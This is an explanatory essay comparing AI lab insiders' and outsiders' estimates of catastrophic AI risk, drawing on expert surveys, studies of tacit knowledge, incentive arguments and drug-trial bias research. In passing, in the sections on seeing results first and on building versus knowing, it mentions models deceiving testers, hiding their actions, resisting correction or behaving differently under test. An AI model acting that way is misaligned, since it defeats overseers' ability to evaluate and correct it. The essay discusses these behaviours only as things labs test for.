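# Do AI lab insiders judge catastrophic risk better than outsiders, or are they biased?

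## Who the insiders are, and whether their risk estimates differ from everyone else's

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of their employees say publicly that AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control over its own affairs. Others in the same line of work think these fears are greatly exaggerated. Both groups have access to unreleased models and internal test results. Their salaries, shares, careers and reputations also depend on what the rest of the world believes about AI.

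Insiders might judge the danger differently from everyone else because they have better evidence or more skill (the knowledge explanation). They might also be biased by interest, loyalty or motivated reasoning, which means believing what it suits one to believe (the bias explanation). Both could be true of the same person, and either could raise or lower an estimate, because a lab employee could have private grounds for alarm or for calm and could benefit from either. But the first question is whether insiders' estimates differ from other people's at all.

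### Terms

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. An insider is an executive or member of the technical staff now working at such a company. An outsider is someone who judges AI risk without access to a frontier lab's internal results. This includes most computer science professors and, for example, an engineer who builds fraud-detection models for a bank. Private information means the results, training details and models that people inside a lab know about but the lab has not released. Former employees fit neither group well because they left with private information that becomes outdated.

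Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Researchers use very different thresholds for catastrophe, so a risk estimate means little without its definition and time frame. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts it as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, which today would mean roughly 800 million deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, among other thresholds. Under this broader definition, its panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

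Insiders disagree about the risk. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were racing to build systems they could not control. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe below 1%. Individual quotations don't show which view is typical, so surveys are a better starting point.

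### What AI researchers say in surveys

The best-known numbers come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed authors at the main AI conferences four times since 2016. The 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. One question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. The 2026 study put the same question to an audience at Harvard who had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and their mean was 50.5%.

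AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, reports the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening. On the same general question, the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen slightly to 18.3%. When three versions of the question are pooled, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Answers varied widely, with a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

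These figures depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 round, a second question asked people to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of machines that outperform humans at everything. The outcome labelled "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" got a mean of 9% (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*), a little over half the direct question's mean. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had declined to take part because many questions took the point of view of people already worried about existential risk. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that at least one survey ought to find out whether researchers share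 this worry, and that her organisation's views are more mixed than people assume. She has since answered the methodological complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Nine in ten invitations went unanswered, and nobody can say with confidence which way that biases the result.

The headline figures also pool academics with people in companies, so they describe the field as a whole. A survey from University College London (UCL) gets closer to a comparison. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They think it is the largest survey of AI researchers. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and deliberately didn't ask for probabilities. They then sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse,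 misinformation and jobs. Existential risk came to 3.4%, and a separate category for alignment and control (whether AI systems stay in line with human intentions) came to 4.0%.

The paper doesn't break down existential worry by sector, but Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% held steady between academia and industry. This comparison is useful but coarse, because about 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. That leaves some 850 written answers from everyone else, including government employees, and at a rate of 3.4%, about 29 of those would mention existential worry. With a sample that size, a doubling of existential worry outside academia would be noticeable, but a gap of a percentage point could easily be missed.

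Researchers in firms did answer some other questions differently. They were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). But existential worry seems to depend more on what researchers expect of the technology than on where they work. Among respondents who think artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people in every area) is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 1% of those who think it is not.

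The UCL figure of 3% doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figure of 10%. A researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still write "misinformation" when allowed only one answer, because misinformation is already here. More of the AI Impacts respondents were concerned about misinformation too. In the 2024 round, 83% considered AI-assisted false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

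A third survey separates respondents by role. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings before respondents read any persuasive material:

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
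|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Industry and academic respondents gave similar answers, while safety researchers differed widely from both. Industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics, by 0.3 of a point, that the risks are overstated. That gap is too small to rely on, given that industry made up only 16% of the sample. The averages in the table are exactly what 14 industry respondents and seven safety researchers would produce. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also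 funded the survey. The large gap is therefore between people who chose to work on AI safety and people who did not. Field found that familiarity with the safety literature was associated with greater concern, but this doesn't show whether reading the literature creates concern or concern leads people to read it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has been running a more systematic comparison called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it asks a standing panel for forecasts, most of which can eventually be checked against events. The institute's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), lists the intended members as top-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, policy experts and "key technical staff at frontier AI companies". At launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry,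 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. The institute also puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public.

The first results came out in November 2025. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on each question where one answer clearly implied faster AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a difference significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy people largely expect the same future, which counts against the common view that company employees believe in rapid AI progress and economists doubt it. Individuals disagreed far more than professions did. For example, the most bullish quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI will substantially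 help to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while the least bullish quarter gave 30% or lower.

The heads of frontier labs, by contrast, had views well outside the middle of the panel's range. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The comparison is rough because the executives never answered the panel's questions. The institute took their views from essays, interviews and posts, where "could" has no stated probability attached and bold claims get more attention than cautious ones. Still, the gap is large enough that loose wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

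At launch, the institute described three scenarios for 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. Critics pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for reality, which is a forecast of vote shares rather than a probability. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 51% chance of an unmistakable explosion in AI capabilities by 2030 and a 49% chance of almost no progress. She should expect either nearly everyone or nearly no one to pick "rapid", and no single percentage conveys that belief. The critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a good deal of progress, and that respondents could not reject all three. The institute accepted the point about vote shares and rewrote the result to say that the average expert expects 23%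 of panellists to choose "rapid". The comparison between professions does not depend on this question, but the 23% figure can no longer be used as a probability when contrasting experts with lab leaders.

More importantly, LEAP's launch results covered the speed of AI progress and its effects on work and science, but not catastrophic risk. Two people who agree on the speed can still disagree completely about the danger. The institute has since asked experts about danger too, and the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if capabilities advance rapidly by 2030.

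### Why "industry" does not mean "frontier lab"

All these comparisons define industry too broadly to isolate lab insiders. For UCL, industry meant working for any firm, and the respondents came from 92 countries. For Field, it meant an "industry engineer or researcher in AI/ML/related field". LEAP is the most informative here because the institute published a breakdown of its 76 industry respondents. Twenty worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company. The other 56 are mostly outsiders, who may know a great deal about AI but have no more access to an unreleased OpenAI model than a professor has.

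Grouping frontier lab staff with other industry respondents hides differences between them. Suppose that lab staff put the risk at 20% on average and everyone else puts it at 10%. An industry group with LEAP's proportions would then average 12.6%, and its median might not change. Individual answers vary so widely that a shift this small probably wouldn't show up in a panel of 76. Lab staff could therefore differ substantially from everyone else even if a survey finds no difference between industry and academia.

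Recruitment makes this worse, because AI Impacts and UCL both find survey respondents through their published papers. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' own organisers think frontier company researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences it draws on. The company staff such a survey does reach are those who still publish, and they may well not be the ones who know most about unreleased systems.

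Field's categories are another problem. He asked people to choose between "industry" and "AI safety researcher", so a safety researcher at Anthropic or DeepMind would probably choose the second. Many of the insiders who have warned about the risks hold such jobs, and leaving them out of the industry group would make lab staff look less worried than they are.

The obvious remedy is a survey of frontier lab staff alone, with a known sample and a clear question about catastrophic risk. No such survey has come to light, though the labs may have run their own and kept the results private. The closest substitute is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers at frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of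 the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that AI systems improving AI systems would lead to explosive growth. Lab staff may have seen something the academics had not, or people who believe in explosive growth may be more likely to work at labs, but one cannot tell from 25 interviews which explanation is right.

In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade does not claim that its interviewees are typical. It found them through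 its own contacts, people with something to say were more willing to be interviewed, and safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series.

Even so, Hubinger's estimate of 10% is less unusual than the reaction to it suggests, since about half of the researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave at least that much. The estimates are not fully comparable, because Hubinger's covered only extinction within ten years, whereas the survey's general question also counted permanent disempowerment and set no deadline. He is therefore more alarmed than a respondent who gave the same 10%. The respondents also answered in December 2024, before the models that Hubinger and Nanda now work with existed.

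## The case that builders know better

The simplest reason to trust insiders about the danger is that they know more about the systems. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a 2024 collection of quotations, makes this argument cautiously. It says that the risk is difficult to evaluate, but that people who develop AI for a living "are likely to have some advantages in making such judgments". Developers often understand the technology best, may have better access to the newest work and to what is going on in the industry, and often make the decisions that drive the industry.

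Lab leaders' power to make decisions is a reason to find out what they think, but unlike the other reasons, it doesn't make their judgment more accurate. A chief executive who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will act on that belief even if it is wrong. However, he also knows what his company has decided and why, and that does help his accuracy.

According to the knowledge explanation, builders have three advantages: they see results before other people do, they have hands-on skill that nobody can write down, and they know what their company actually does about safety. An insider may have only some of these advantages. A chief executive hears about unreleased models but may never have trained one, while an engineer who left two years ago still has the skill but no longer sees the latest results.

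### Seeing results first

In early 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory built a gas laser that worked at full atmospheric pressure, but the laser stayed secret until 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a sociologist's study of how the technique spread, reports that nobody else had got beyond about half an atmosphere by then. An outsider in 1969 could sensibly have concluded from the published evidence that such a laser was impractical, when one already existed.

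Staff at a frontier lab may have the same advantage as the Canadians. They might know that an unreleased model deceived its testers, or that a new training method made models much easier to control. This advantage lasts only until the lab publishes what it knows.

### Skill that nobody can write down

After 1970, other laboratories knew that the laser worked and how its inventors had designed it, but many still couldn't build one. Collins explains in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that the journals contained very good information, yet people who relied on articles built something that looked like a laser but wouldn't lase. Anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen the capacitor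 mounted on a frame close to the electrode. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins reported that no scientist had built the laser from written sources alone and that every successful copier had learned something crucial through personal contact.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge to describe this. His summary was that we can know more than we can tell. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. The definition covers several different things:

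- tricks of the trade that an expert keeps secret or a journal has no room to print
- details an expert leaves out because she doesn't realise the newcomer needs them
- things she can show but not describe
- habits whose importance she hasn't noticed
- abilities, such as forming a grammatical sentence, that people use without knowing how they do it

An AI lab could publish its trade secrets tomorrow, but outsiders would probably have to work alongside its staff to pick up the rest.

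Collins's main example is an experiment on sapphire crystals. For about 20 years, a group in Moscow had claimed that vibrations in sapphire die away extremely slowly. Its best figure was eight times higher than anyone outside Moscow could measure. The result depended partly on grease on the thread that held the crystal. According to a Nature editorial, Western researchers struggled with various lubricants for years before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

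Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high measurement. But the care and skill the Glasgow group saw convinced them within days that the Russian results were genuine, and they stayed convinced through months of failure. In June 1999, with the Russian back in Glasgow, they got a result close to the ones from Moscow. Close contact had given them a correct belief long before they had evidence that would have persuaded a sceptic. An AI researcher who "just knows" that a danger is real, or that it isn't, could be in the same position. But the Glasgow group might also have trusted an equally impressive colleague who was mistaken. Repeating the measurement eventually showed them that their trust was justified, and nobody can test a forecast of human extinction that way.

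### The nuclear weapons designers

Tacit knowledge matters in dangerous technologies too. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the world could in a sense uninvent nuclear weapons, because the designers' skill would be lost as they died during a long period of disarmament, even though the textbook physics would survive.

A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* makes the argument more fully, drawing on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but still relied on a "feel" for what would work and which parts of the programs to trust. One tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful. One interviewee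 estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

The history of the bomb partly supports this testimony. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime American project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Much of that time went into building an atomic industry from nothing, so not all of the four years can count as evidence for tacit knowledge. The Livermore laboratory, which the United States set up in 1952, had access to the diagrams and data from the original laboratory at Los Alamos, and its first three tests were still failures or disappointments, though it had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos's designs.

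There is also evidence against the argument. The first test by each new nuclear state seems to have succeeded, which is surprising if the craft is hard to acquire. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a crude bomb may need much less of it than an advanced one. They also advise treating the designers' testimony with caution, since some of it was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and the designers' jobs were at stake. The same caution applies to AI staff, because outsiders can't easily check a claim to knowledge that nobody can write down.

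### What an AI engineer might sense

The closest equivalent for an AI engineer is probably sensing that a training run is going wrong. Training a large model involves adjusting billions of numbers over weeks or months, while engineers watch a curve that shows how badly the model is predicting its data. Sometimes the curve jumps. It may recover by itself or the run may be ruined, so the engineers have to decide whether to wait or go back to an earlier saved copy. An engineer who has watched many runs may make this decision better than she can explain it. Similarly, a researcher who has read thousands of a model's answers may notice that it behaves differently during a test before she can explain how she noticed.

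Nobody seems to have interviewed AI engineers the way MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapons designers, so it's unclear how much of the engineers' skill is tacit. They may rely on tacit skill less than bomb designers do, because a large part of an AI system is code, which anyone who has it can copy exactly. Even a good intuition for training runs is not the same as a good intuition for catastrophic risk, because intuition generally depends on quick feedback. An engineer finds out within days whether she was right about a jump in the training curve, but she gets no such feedback about catastrophes.

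### Knowing what the company does about safety

The last claim of the knowledge explanation is that insiders know how their company works, because written procedures rarely describe everything an organisation does. One of MacKenzie's sources says the documents for making nuclear weapons were never exact enough for someone else to reproduce the product, and workers in the plants learned to fill the gaps. When a component got a nick or a scratch, the plant sent a report to the designers, who judged whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. Someone with only the specifications wouldn't have known which scratches the designers accepted.

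Suppose an AI lab publishes a policy of testing every model for dangerous abilities before release. Its staff know how much time the testers got, what happened when a result came close to the limit, and whether anyone has ever delayed a release because of it. They may also know what their leaders say in private, which an outsider can't easily find out. An employee at one leading company told The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, that they had discussed extinction risk at length with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", and that the concern was usually genuine. This is one anonymous person's word, and it shows at most that the founders are sincere, not that they are right.

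Insiders have this knowledge mostly about their own company. Someone at an unusually careful lab could be reassured by what she sees there and underestimate the risk, because a catastrophe could start at a rival whose precautions she knows little about.

### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

People who understand AI disagree about which way the evidence points, which weakens the argument that understanding is what counts. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told a New Yorker writer in 2023: "I know how it works, so there's nothing there." According to The Obsolete Newsletter, he compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never once worried about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, has claimed that "people who understand AI well are more worried than people who understand it poorly". Huang sells chips to the companies that train frontier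 models, and Graham is best known as an investor; neither trains such models for a living.

Huang's argument is weak even if he knows how AI works. "All it's doing is processing data," he said, but a program that empties someone's bank account is also just processing data. The weapons designers also knew how their devices worked. The physics was well established, yet they couldn't calculate the result of an explosion from first principles, and they called a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25% of it. Elsewhere in the profile, Huang said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, a precaution that a microwave doesn't need.

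Data could support or refute Graham's claim. In *Is this true?*, a user of LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, quoted it and asked for evidence. The replies offered very little. One commenter compared AI researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, from a 2022 survey, with the 12% of Americans who expected an extremely bad outcome, and saw no great difference. But we can't learn much from comparing a probability with a share of people.

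Other commenters pointed out that some people went into machine learning because of LessWrong, so their worry may have come before their understanding. Someone who meets AI researchers through LessWrong and everyone else through family will also find the researchers more worried, but this could simply reflect who uses LessWrong. Field's finding that people more familiar with the safety literature are more concerned has a similar weakness.

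How closely people work with a technology does not reliably predict how much they trust it. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and ignorant people to fear it, and says that several studies suggest a more complicated pattern. Two winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, disagree about AI risk despite their shared expertise. Yann LeCun wrote in 2023 that people had "ridiculously overblown" the problem of aligning AI, while Geoffrey Hinton said in 2024 that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable number.

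Both quotations come from the AI Impacts collection, whose authors expect "strong selection bias" in whom and what they quote, and warn that quotations may be out of date or lack context. A writer could make Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of that award, or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sound alarmed or relaxed without misquoting him. Bengio said in 2018 that scenarios of runaway superintelligence were "not realistic", but in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training very large AI systems. Altman said in January 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and immediately added that he worried more about accidental misuse in the short term.

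### Building a thing and knowing what it will do

Someone could have all these advantages and still not know what the technology will do in the world. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that many of the people who had built the atomic bombs first faced the full human meaning of their work when reports of the horrors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki reached Los Alamos. The damage AI does will depend partly on who gets hold of it, what governments allow and how rival companies behave, and engineers learn little about these things from training models. Some builders have admitted ignorance even about the technical side. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, testified in 2018 that some people expected making AGI follow its operators' values to be easy and others expected it to be unimaginably difficult, "but no one knows for sure".

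The best reply is that much of the work of building an AI system is finding out what it does. Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and when they test it, the results are often surprising. These tests look for behaviour that heavily affects whether humans could lose control of AI, such as a model hiding what it is doing or resisting correction. Someone who has watched several generations of models in these tests has an advantage over someone who has only read the published summaries. Weapons designers also learned from tests, and didn't use a new computer program until it could reproduce the results of past explosions.

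This reply works well for the next model, but less well for the systems most extinction estimates are about, which are far more capable than any that exist. One weapons designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that several different models of an explosion could fit all the tests so far, and that any of them could be completely wrong in other circumstances, without the designers knowing which ones.

The builders of the atomic bomb got one question about extinction right. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set off runaway fusion of the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. The leading physicists judged this implausible by common sense, and detailed calculations from well-established nuclear physics supported their judgment. AI researchers also make common-sense judgments about extinction, but they have no established theory for checking them with a similar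 calculation.

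## The case that builders' views follow their interests

People's interests can influence their judgment more when nobody can check it by calculation. Some critics think people at AI companies play down the risk of catastrophe because they would struggle to continue work that everyone found unacceptable. Others think they exaggerate it because a frightening product sounds powerful, which attracts investors, and because frightened governments may write rules that keep out smaller rivals.

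### Playing the danger down

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton said that many people in big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly" (Kumar 2025, *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*), though he made an exception for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hinton worked at Google for about a decade and left partly to speak more freely about safety, according to the interviewer in One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*. If someone that eminent felt constrained, junior staff probably do too. On their book's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, also accuse the labs of routinely downplaying the danger (If Anyone Builds It, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*).

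Hinton's complaint is about what company leaders say, but interests can also change what people believe. There are several ways this could happen:

- **Pay:** an employee's shares lose value if governments or customers decide that the product is too dangerous.
- **Identity:** someone who thinks of herself as doing good will resist the idea that her work could kill people.
- **Self-selection:** people who find the work unacceptable don't apply, or they leave, so those who remain are calmer than the people who considered the job.
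- **Competition:** an engineer who expects a rival to build the same system anyway can conclude that stopping would achieve nothing.

The cynical version of the last argument is that people might as well get rich before they die. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, there may be some truth in this, but such explanations often oversimplify human psychology. Off-the-record interviews with frontier lab researchers support that caution. In Qureshi's summary, the researchers acknowledge the risks and build anyway, for reasons that include optimism about humanity's future, a belief that nobody can change technology's course, and a wish to create a worthy successor to humanity.

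The UCL survey offers a little evidence that researchers in firms play down risks. They were more likely to say that the public worries too much, and they almost never named environmental damage as their main worry (0% against 2% in universities and research organisations), which suits the interests of an industry that uses so much electricity. But O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers in firms were a little more likely to name job losses (9% against 7%), which are just as awkward for a company that sells automation.

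### Playing the danger up

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has made the opposite accusation since at least May 2025, when he said on a podcast that Anthropic had turned legitimate concerns into sensational headlines. That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to him. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it.

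Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column on a conservative website, explains how this could work. An audit costs roughly the same whoever undergoes it. A compulsory safety audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion, but half that of a start-up with $10 million. As a precedent, the column cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never let in a new major carrier. It also notes that Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for a slower pace asks for compulsory audits but doesn't mention product liability, whose cost to Anthropic would rise with the damage its products did. That omission fits the accusation, but there could be many other reasons for it.

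Critics on the left focus more on investment than on regulation. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are also claiming that their work is supremely important and needs enormous sums of money. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also thinks disaster stories impress investors. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, adds that customers may infer that a technology powerful enough to wipe out civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as answering email. Admitting to a danger may also make a company seem honest. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites research going back to the 1940s which found that people can be more persuasive when they acknowledge the weaknesses of their own case.

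All of this assumes that fear brings in money. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked people in finance whether it does and got mixed answers. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that if the models are so dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. An analyst at S&P said that the end of civilisation didn't really come up in meetings with investors, which suggests that warnings neither help nor hurt. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some people feared that talk of doom would backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company. These are opinions, and none of the critics measures how much investment a warning brings in.

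### What drug trials show about informed and interested parties

Even if the incentives are real, they may not distort judgment much. The best measurements of this kind of distortion come from medicine, where a drug company knows more about its own drug than anyone else and makes more money if the trials go well.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The reviewers calculated risk ratios, where 1 means that both kinds of study were equally likely to have a given result.

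| Company-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

For example, if 50 of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored studies would. The reviewers found no difference in how the two groups of studies assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and the company-sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks of study methods don't explain.

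The evidence on effectiveness was rated moderate in quality, and the evidence on overall conclusions was rated low. The figure for harms is the most comparable to a judgment about AI risk but also the least certain, since its range includes both a large bias and no bias.

Knowledge could also explain these figures. Companies may pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in, in which case favourable results would show only that they chose well. Oostrom (2024) tested this in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different funders. Wyeth, for instance, was the only funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a rival's drug, Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

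Across all the drugs, the same drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the others in its trial, when its maker or marketer was involved. Companies did choose more effective drugs to test, so the reply is partly right. But they also chose weaker drugs to compare them with, and neither choice can explain why results differed between trials of the same drugs. Most of that difference arose because trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. The effect was smaller after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

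*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, against 80% of those with mixed funding. By contrast, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of trials of additives in infant formula, found no significant link between funder and conclusion. In that review, 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials were positive, against 7 of the 11 with other funding. The ratio of those rates, about 1.26, is close to the Cochrane figures, but 11 trials are too few to distinguish it from chance.

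An AI lab could mislead people as the drug companies did, by publishing only the test results that suit it, even if everything it published was true. It could also be more wrong than a drug company, because a trial produces data on an agreed measure and a forecast of extinction doesn't. However, the drug studies measured what companies published, not what their scientists believed. Someone at Wyeth may have known how Effexor compared with Prozac. The drug evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust a company's public claims, but a weaker reason to think its staff have deceived themselves.

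### What the bias explanation must rule out

Everyone knows which result a drug company wants, but critics can find a self-interested motive for any statement about AI after the fact. They can say that Amodei is advertising when he says AI could end in catastrophe, and that Huang is protecting his sales when he compares it to a microwave oven. Someone who accepts both explanations without further conditions can dismiss anything an insider says, and no observation could show that the theory of self-interest is wrong.

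The bias explanation is testable only if it predicts which views a person's interests favor before anyone looks at what that person says. For example, if talk of danger attracts investment to the whole industry, Huang should encourage it, because Nvidia sells chips to the companies that receive the money. But he discourages it. A critic could answer that the real benefit comes from regulation, which might protect Anthropic but reduce Nvidia's sales. This version predicts that leading labs will support only rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, so a lab that campaigned for strict liability for its own products would count against it.

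If bias explains builders' views, those views should also change when their interests do. People who sell their shares and move to a university should gradually come to sound like their new colleagues, and so should professors who join a lab. Hinton was franker after he left Google, but he left partly to speak freely, so at least some of his worry came before his interests changed.

Finally, if builders' views follow their interests, people with similar evidence but different stakes should disagree. Surveys so far offer little support for this, because researchers in industry and academia gave similar answers. Many researchers who presumably own no shares in Anthropic are also seriously worried, so commercial interest isn't needed to explain Hubinger's alarm.

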